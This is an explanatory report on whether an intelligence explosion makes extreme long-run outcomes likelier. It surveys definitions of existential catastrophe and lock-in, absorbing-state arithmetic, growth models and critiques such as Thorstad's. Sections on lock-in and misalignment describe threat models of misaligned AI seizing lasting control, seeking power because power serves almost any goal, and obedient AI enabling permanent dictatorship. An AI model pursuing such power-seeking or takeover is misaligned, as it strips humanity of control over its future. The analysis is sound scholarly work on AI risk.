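# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Makes Extreme Outcomes for Humanity More Likely

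## Basic ideas of intelligence explosion, existential catastrophe and lock-in

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Many people who study threats to humanity's survival think it would make extreme long-run outcomes more likely: extinction, permanent rule by machines or a handful of people, or a civilisation that flourishes for a very long time.

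The claim that an intelligence explosion makes extreme outcomes more likely is almost as old as AI research. The British statistician I. J. Good made an early version of it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would occur and people would no longer need to work. He named only two possible outcomes, utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said the result would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

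People disagree partly because the claim depends on several assumptions, and different critics reject different ones. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the pessimistic half of the claim to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these. Some think scientific barriers will stop AI well short of extreme power, while others accept that AI will become extremely powerful but doubt that it will destroy humanity. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) finds that critics of the intelligence explosion itself also differ in their objections. Some doubt the assumed growth rates, some point to bottlenecks such as computing power, and some doubt that a system can keep improving itself for long.

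Critics often treat the case for catastrophe as a single sequence of steps that must all come true, while several defenders reply that it is a collection of separate routes. This difference affects how likely catastrophe seems. To use invented figures, a route with five steps that each have a 70% chance has about a 17% chance overall, but if there are three independent routes of that kind, the chance that at least one comes true is about 42%. Real routes are unlikely to be independent. Pessimists do reason along different routes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of argument, records 14 chains from 12 speakers in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals displaces humanity. In another six chains, from four speakers, the gap in intelligence alone leaves humans unable to control or bargain with the AI, whatever its goals.

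### Good's argument

Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make.

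Most quotations of Good's sentence leave out its final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary film-maker James Barrat restores it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is awkward because Good did not assume that people would work out how to control the machine themselves, so it would have to be willing to help them before it could teach them how to keep it that way.

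Good's view of the outcome changed from one extreme to the other. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note that Barrat found, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic can see exactly what there is to deny:

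1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also makes an exception in every premise for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one better than any that humans could design. Since humans designed the first machine, the new one is better than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the next.

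So far, the argument establishes only that intelligence keeps rising, which is not enough for an explosion. Each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer, and whether it would is a question for mathematics and measurement. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers accepts for simplicity while admitting that others might not. It concludes only that superintelligence will exist. Chalmers lists the end of poverty, a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results, but inferring any of these from superintelligence requires further premises.

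### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Cost matters because an AI that matched a good researcher at a hundred times the salary would change little. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. AGI could take over all AI research from people, and an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence.

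In December 2026 AI already does part of that research. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and it has run experiments that improve AI systems step by step. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that AI's help with research probably explains most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Ord notes that companies increasingly talk of having an AI system do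 more and more of the work of building its successor. He calls this process recursive self-improvement, a term he uses broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does not have to hate anyone or be conscious to do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the belief that it must be conscious a common misconception. Even a powerful misaligned AI might not cause disaster. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) looks for conditions under which humans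 could survive, from a world where they can impose credible sanctions on the AI to the bleakest case, where a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out all intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself. He contrasted such outcomes with global disasters that would be horrible but that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

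Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. Only a "bang", in which intelligent life dies out suddenly, requires extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops beyond roughly its present level. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what we value.

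An existential catastrophe therefore does not require extinction. A world government could use advanced surveillance to make revolt impossible, and most people who ever live could do so in misery under it. Humanity would survive but lose most of what it might have become. Or machines might keep some humans in reserves, as humans keep pandas, well fed and carefully bred but with no say in anything that matters. Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* includes such a case, called "Zookeeper", in which the surviving humans lament their fate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that humans might permanently lose their agency without an acute catastrophe, and that recovery might be possible after a severe one. Anyone who calls an outcome existential therefore has to explain why humanity could not recover from it.

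Human extinction is not sufficient for existential catastrophe either. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), notes that our species will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down. Bostrom's later wording, from 2013, therefore refers to "premature" extinction. Greaves adds that Homo sapiens might evolve into something else, or give way to successors as intelligent and as capable of well-being as we are, and that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She thinks the same holds even if the successor is AI that feels nothing, provided that it goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

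Under Bostrom's definition, an AI civilisation that killed every human would cause an existential catastrophe only if it then made poor use of the future, because it would itself be intelligent life originating on Earth. Many readers will find this cold, which is a reason to use a separate word, annihilation, for the death of all humans, whether or not an AI civilisation survives them.

### What "potential" means

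Bostrom's definition depends heavily on the word "potential", which Greaves shows is hard to define. If it means the value of the best future still open to us, which is a natural reading, then hardly any event reduces it, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. In a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading our potential is intact, even though the takeover is surely the kind of event the definition is meant to cover.

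Greaves prefers to work with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V] - E_X[V]\bigr)$$

where E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C[V] is its expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. To see how this handles the dictatorship, give extinction the value 0 and the present outlook 100. After the takeover there is a 99% chance of a future worth 5, say, and a 1% chance of an escape that restores the full 100. The expected value has dropped to just under 6. That is a loss of about 94%, and the takeover qualifies on either threshold.

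Another proposal measures potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects it because in many of the feared scenarios, people's failure to act well is what makes the outcome a catastrophe. Permanent dictatorship, for example, would not count as a danger if one assumed the best conduct.

Defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value has a problem, because new information alone can change expected value. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that discovering that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe on such a definition, and he leaves the problem unsolved. Greaves's solution is to count what an event would cause and ignore what it would only reveal. The discovery would not shrink the universe, so it would not be a catastrophe. This solution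 seems right, but it makes the definition depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can know with much confidence for events on this scale.

### Lock-in and takeover

A lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain. In Greaves's example "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. The lock-in happens on the day of the takeover, even if nobody outside that circle ever learns of it.

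A lock-in can also be good, as a secure and lasting end to war would be. Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt coined the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. Greaves lists the industrial revolution as a possible past example and friendly advanced AI as a possible future one. She also shows that a single development can create the chance of both extremes. If the development would make the future enormously better, and its chances are neither very high nor very low, then it is a eucatastrophe if it happens and a catastrophe if it doesn't.

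The bad lock-ins that people fear from AI differ in who ends up in charge. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI gains lasting control over the world against human wishes. In a human takeover, a person, company or state uses obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents misalignment and misuse as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI able to dominate humanity would have a reason to do so, because power helps with almost any goal. A fully aligned AGI would by definition pursue human goals, and some humans have terrible goals. Successful alignment would therefore guard against an AI takeover but give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Bostrom listed both dangers in 2002. He described a superintelligence with faulty goals, and also a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. In the second case, the whole later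 world might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of the superintelligence's owners or designers.

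## What "more extreme" can mean, and whether middling futures last

The claim that an intelligence explosion would make the future more extreme may mean that the future will differ greatly from today. It may mean that the future's value has a wider spread, so that very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely. It may mean that this value falls into two clusters, one close to worthless and the other close to the best possible. Or it may mean that the future's course will become fixed sooner, and permanently. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

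### Four claims, with a distribution for each

The table uses invented figures to show how the four claims differ. The long-run future can have one of five values, from 10 (humanity achieves little of what it could have) to 90 (it achieves most of it). The top row is a starting outlook, and each row below it shows an outlook in which one of the four claims is true. "Transformed" is the chance that we would not recognise the world of 2200. "Settled" is the chance that by 2200 nothing can change the long-run course any more.

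| Outlook | Value 10 | Value 30 | Value 50 | Value 70 | Value 90 | Transformed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Very different from today | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Wider spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two clusters | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Settled sooner | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 90% |

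The average value is 50 in every row. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 22 at the starting point and 28 in the wider-spread row, where all five values are equally likely. In the two-cluster row it is 20, slightly below the starting point, because the far ends have emptied along with the middle.

A very different future need not be better or worse than a familiar one. Trillions of our descendants might live as software and be about as happy as people are now. A mediocre society could also become permanent, for instance under a world constitution that nobody can amend.

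The claims are not completely independent. The version of the two-cluster claim that matters most in this debate, Dichotomy, puts one cluster near zero and the other near the top. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines it as the claim that the value of the future has a strongly two-peaked distribution whatever we do. Our actions could still shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, but they could not move the future outside both. Dichotomy implies a wide spread, since the standard deviation is 40 if half the probability is at 10 and half at 90, but the converse does not hold. The same paper gives an example of a settled future without two clusters. If somebody becomes dictator of a perfectly stable world regime, the resulting society's value could lie anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

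A well-known 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why blurs these distinctions. It describes every species as wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and "species immortality" on the other, and argues that superintelligence will probably knock humanity off one way or the other. It credits Bostrom with the idea that no species returns from either state. In this picture, the future is transformed, settled and two-sided all at once. But the two sides differ only in whether the species survives, so a species that lives forever under a tyrant falls on the same side as one that flourishes.

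### Bostrom's four families of futures

The balance beam metaphor raises the question of how long a middling future can last. This matters for the rest of the argument because, if middling futures never last, humanity will reach one extreme or the other with or without an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted the possibilities into four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and nothing meaningful replaces it.
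- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation falls and rebuilds again and again, without ever permanently leaving the range of technology that goes with a human way of life.
- **Plateau:** technology levels off, either about where it is now or somewhat higher.
- **Posthumanity:** the human condition changes radically. A population above a trillion would be enough, and so would a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare.

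An abrupt "singularity" and a slow climb over many centuries both count as routes to posthumanity.

He finds a plateau at today's level implausible because it would mean that we have reached the final human condition in the middle of the fastest change our species has known, and because it would break several long trends. In 2007 he calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100.

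A plateau somewhat above today's level is harder to dismiss, so Bostrom asks what could stop technology there. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only delay it if people can break the work into feasible steps. To prevent it, the required systems would have to be so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error, and this would have to be true for biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. Humanity might instead choose to stop, but that choice would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. It also could not rely on mind control or total surveillance, because those might themselves transform the human condition.

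This reasoning relies on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills up. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too hard to develop even with unlimited time, and nobody can rule that out.

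The argument from choice seems the least secure of the three. Bostrom grants that a plateau is more likely to last than recurrent collapse, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance might prevent change. Such a world would be middling in technology, but its course would be settled and life in it might be wretched. The four families differ in technology, not in value. If the middle families are unstable, the future will probably be very different from today, but not necessarily very good or very bad, since a posthuman civilisation could be either or somewhere in between.

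### Recurrent collapse and the status quo

Recurrent collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that see it coming, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom concludes that such a cycle would need a finely calibrated mechanism and would probably end eventually, in extinction, a sustainable civilisation or posthumanity.

A simulation gives this limited support. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled ten possible futures over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In the model, technology grows by a fixed amount each year while resources run down. Civilisation collapses when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for a period, and then restarts with part of its resources restored. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed, but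 the researchers had set them up with no disasters and no resource depletion. In "Ouroboros", a future designed to be cyclical, civilisation collapsed about twice on average. Fast depletion and poor recovery raised this to as many as eight times, while slow depletion and good recovery prevented collapse.

So the cycle depends on its settings, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. But the researchers chose those settings to fit each story rather than estimating them from data. Their equations also leave out extinction and escape, since a recovery follows every collapse, so the model cannot show how long a real cycle would last.

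*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's through a broader survey. It distinguishes four types of long-term path: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last and that civilisation will probably "either die out or transform". The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the record of mass extinctions suggests that a civilisation like ours would not last even that long. They add that technology and society are changing fast, and that farming and industry have already transformed human life.

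The significance of this finding depends on what counts as the status quo, which Baum and colleagues admit is fuzzy. They count a path as status quo if today's observers would broadly recognise the result. But a few thousand years of ordinary economic growth would produce something nobody today would recognise, so on a strict reading the finding is nearly true by definition. Baum and colleagues also concede that they may be underestimating how durable our civilisation is, though they think people living in it are at least as likely to overestimate its durability.

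They think extinction would be difficult to reach without a decisive blow. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000, and survivors on a continent would have room to multiply and perhaps to farm again. Many disasters would therefore leave humanity in another middling future rather than at either extreme.

### The argument from absorbing states

A simple calculation gives the general reason for thinking that the middle cannot last. An absorbing state is a condition that, once entered, is never or almost never left. Extinction is the obvious example, and a permanently secure civilisation may be another. Suppose that a world in neither state has a chance p_k of entering one of them in year k. The chance that it is still in between after t years is

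$$S(t) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_t)$$

If a middling world always has a 0.1% chance per year of reaching either the good extreme or the bad one, about 37% of such worlds are still middling after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000. Even a small constant yearly chance means that almost every world eventually reaches one of the extremes, however that chance is split between them.

The result depends on the chance not falling to zero too fast. Bostrom notes the same condition for recurrent collapse, a pattern he says will eventually break unless the chance of a break falls to zero fast enough. The table shows how much difference this makes. All four cases use 0.1% a year as a starting point or as one of the possibilities.

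| Yearly chance of entering an absorbing state | In between after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1% in the first century, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 75% | 60% | 38% |
| Constant but unknown: equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001% | 68% | 45% | 0.002% |

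If the yearly chance of entering an absorbing state halves every century, the yearly chances add up to about 0.2 over all time, so about 82% of worlds never enter one. If the chance fades more slowly, as in the third row, every world eventually enters one, but this can take much more than a million years.

The risk of extinction may fall over time, because humanity might spread to other planets or might already have made all the dangerous inventions and survived them. But a civilisation of that kind would usually have become posthuman already, so its future would no longer be a middling one. For a middling future to last, the chance of transformation has to fade as well. People would have to keep getting better at avoiding both disaster and radical change, and it is hard to see why they would.

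A more serious problem is that nobody has measured the rate. In the bottom row, which gives a much lower rate an even chance, 45% of worlds are still in between after 10,000 years. Humans lived for roughly 100,000 years without entering either state, which suggests that the rate was once very low, but this is weak evidence about the rate in a world with nuclear weapons and AI. Life on Earth has kept changing for more than three billion years without settling into a final arrangement.

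Some of the supposed end states may also not be absorbing. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) uses the weaker notion of a "persistent state", in which the world can be expected to remain for an extremely long time. This expectation is an average, so a small chance of an enormous duration can dominate it. A regime with a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected life of at least ten million years, even if it will almost certainly fall within a century. The paper counts human existence itself as a persistent state, along with human extinction and various futures controlled by a superintelligence.

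Extinction is the only one of these outcomes that is plainly permanent for humanity. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might slip back into a human condition. Suppose that each year a middling world has a 0.05% chance of extinction and a 0.05% chance of reaching a flourishing state, and that a flourishing world has a 0.01% chance of falling back. Every world then eventually goes extinct, and one that has just begun to flourish has on average about 22,000 years left. Flourishing can therefore be a lasting outcome alongside extinction only if it is almost perfectly secure. A permanent dictatorship needs the same kind of security, and whether AI could provide it depends on the technical means of preserving a regime or its values.

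A state can also be both absorbing and middling. Blanco and colleagues cite Wong and Bartlett's proposal that a civilisation facing burnout might deliberately curb its expansion and reach a long-term balance, called "homeostatic awakening". If the yearly 0.1% is divided into 0.03% for extinction, 0.03% for flourishing and 0.04% for a permanent modest balance of this sort, practically every world still settles, but 40% of them settle in the middle. The calculation therefore supports the claim that the future's course will be settled some day. Showing that it will settle at an extreme also requires an argument like Bostrom's that nothing could hold a civilisation at a moderate level for good.

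### What an intelligence explosion would add

This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even AI. A low but steady rate of risk and invention is enough, given time. If the argument is right, extreme outcomes are already very likely in the long run, so an explosion can add little to their probability.

An intelligence explosion could make extreme outcomes happen sooner. Suppose it raised the yearly chance of entering an absorbing state from 0.1% to 5% for twenty years. About 64% of worlds would enter one in that time, compared with about 2% without an explosion. After 10,000 years the difference would have almost vanished, since nearly every world would have entered one either way. But if the ordinary chance halves every century, the explosion would reduce the share of worlds that never enter one from 82% to about 30%. An explosion would therefore matter more to whether middling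 futures end if they are less likely to end without it.

An explosion might also change how likely each end state is. Even if every world eventually settles, for example, half might go extinct after a fast approach, compared with a fifth after a slow one. An explosion could also make extinction less likely, for instance by bringing protection against other dangers sooner. We can't tell from the absorbing-state calculation which effect is more likely, because it treats all end states alike.

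## Whether AI could improve itself explosively

Whether AI would improve itself faster and faster, as Good expected, depends on how much each gain in ability helps it find the next. Economists already had a simple equation for this kind of feedback, and much of the recent work on intelligence explosions starts from it.

### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on its current level:

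$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back on itself. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, and if r is negative, the yearly gains shrink. Between 0 and 1, the gains increase, but capability still grows more slowly than an exponential curve. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. Above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A then passes every finite level before a certain date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote that mathematicians call a singularity.

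Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, so small differences in r soon lead to enormous differences in doubling time. In this table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| r | Second doubling takes | Thousandfold growth takes | Millionfold growth takes | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | none |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | 2,500 years | none |
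| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years | 2 years | after 2 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation can still be useful if it fits well for a while, perhaps across many orders of magnitude, before something outside the model slows the process.

To estimate r, researchers have borrowed a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, called semi-endogenous growth:

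$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. This makes the exponent on A less than 1, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth if the number of researchers stays fixed.

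AI changes the result because AI can supply the labour. Suppose that A is the computational efficiency of AI that does research as well as a human, and that C is the computing power devoted to research. The amount of labour is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With C constant, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour force, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. If λ were 0.6 and β 0.4, the growth rate would rise by about 15% with every doubling, and growth would be explosive. If the values were swapped, the growth rate would fall by about 13% with every doubling.

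In this model, AI gets cheaper to run but no smarter, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that raises its intelligence. He adds that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

### Ord on generation time

In the equation with a power of A, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power, and that other equations behave differently. Take

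$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Under this equation A eventually outgrows every exponential curve, but it never reaches an asymptote. It squares in each equal stretch of time. If it starts at 10, it reaches 100 after one stretch, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, and it stays finite for ever. To test any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive, one adds up the time needed for each small gain:

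$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite, and for A log A it is infinite. Ord thinks such an equation is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He admits that such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

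The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that one round of AI improving AI takes, which Ord calls the generation time. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, when a company trains a new model or installs faster chips. If every round takes six months, only 20 rounds fit into ten years, and 20 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and capability to grow without limit over those rounds.

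In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling regularly, a trend known as Moore's law. If AI researchers took over the work of continuing this trend, each doubling of speed would halve the time they needed for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, with a singularity at the end of the fourth year. But a singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, no matter how much each round achieved.

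Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better method for the main part of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software around it, but repeated rewrites would probably soon stop helping if the model itself didn't change. He expects that AI could cut all these times substantially, but only down to some minimum.

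Capability might then grow exponentially at first, at the pace of human research, and faster than exponentially as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, and would eventually flatten out. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, a lack of training data for some skills and defects in the AI that starts the process. Some of these are far below the limits of intelligence itself, so an explosion might stop well short of the near-omniscient machine that some discussions assume, and two explosions might stop at different levels.

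His results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never reach a singularity if that pattern continued, even though it looks like the approach to one. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the process. None of this implies that self-improving AI would be slow or safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

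### The 25-fold estimate

AI could also speed up research greatly without improving itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case on how fast total research effort could grow. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, once it matches the human total, would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued.

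The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. As evidence for the second trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) when OpenAI released it in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. They think 25 is probably too low, because improvements made after a model's main training might raise it to 75, and companies could run smarter models as well as more of them.

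Suppose AI and human effort start out equal. A year later, AI effort is 25 times as large and human effort has barely changed, so the total has grown 13-fold. AI doesn't have to cause any of this growth. Investors could pay for the chips and human engineers could make the models cheaper, so the argument would work even if r were well below 1.

This depends on the trends lasting until AI effort matches human effort and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as power supply. Together with better algorithms, that would increase effective training compute about fivefold a year over a decade, compared with at least tenfold a year recently.

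Progress also does not rise in proportion to effort. If research output rose only with the square root of effort, for instance, 25 times the effort would give five times the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, but they expect slower gains wherever research needs long or expensive experiments, as in drug development and particle physics. Given their argument, a burst of rapid progress is likely if AI reaches human level on current trends, but whether AI would then improve itself explosively is a separate question.

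### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He rejects the assumption that AI's intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. For example, population growth was so rapid in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population in 2026, but the growth has since slowed.

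The philosophical arguments Thorstad examines offer much less than that. To support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. As Thorstad replies, this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

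Thorstad's main positive argument is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research as research productivity fell 18-fold. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

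The growth model already includes this difficulty as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of an explosion build it into their models. The dispute is over whether β is larger than λ, which his own example can help to estimate. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. In Jones's model these figures imply that λ was about five times β. If chips could have supplied all the research labour, r would have been above 1 and progress would have accelerated. So diminishing returns as steep as those in Thorstad's example would not prevent an explosion. The calculation is rough, and it assumes that research needs only labour, whereas chip research also needs factories, materials and experiments.

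That makes his objection about bottlenecks the more serious one. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some such obstacle to remain, whether in algorithms already near their best possible performance, in the mining and construction that new hardware requires, or in the laws of physics. Ord's minimum generation time is also a bottleneck, and the two agree that growth would slow at some point. But a tenfold speed-up lasting several years would still be enormous, and Thorstad's argument doesn't include an estimate of how soon the slowdown would come.

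Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements. Transistor counts grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. The usual rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Progress can therefore be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another, and the chess example doesn't show which scale reflects the ability to do AI research. Thorstad is right to ask anyone who talks of a thousandfold increase in intelligence what the number refers to.

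### Faster progress at Anthropic

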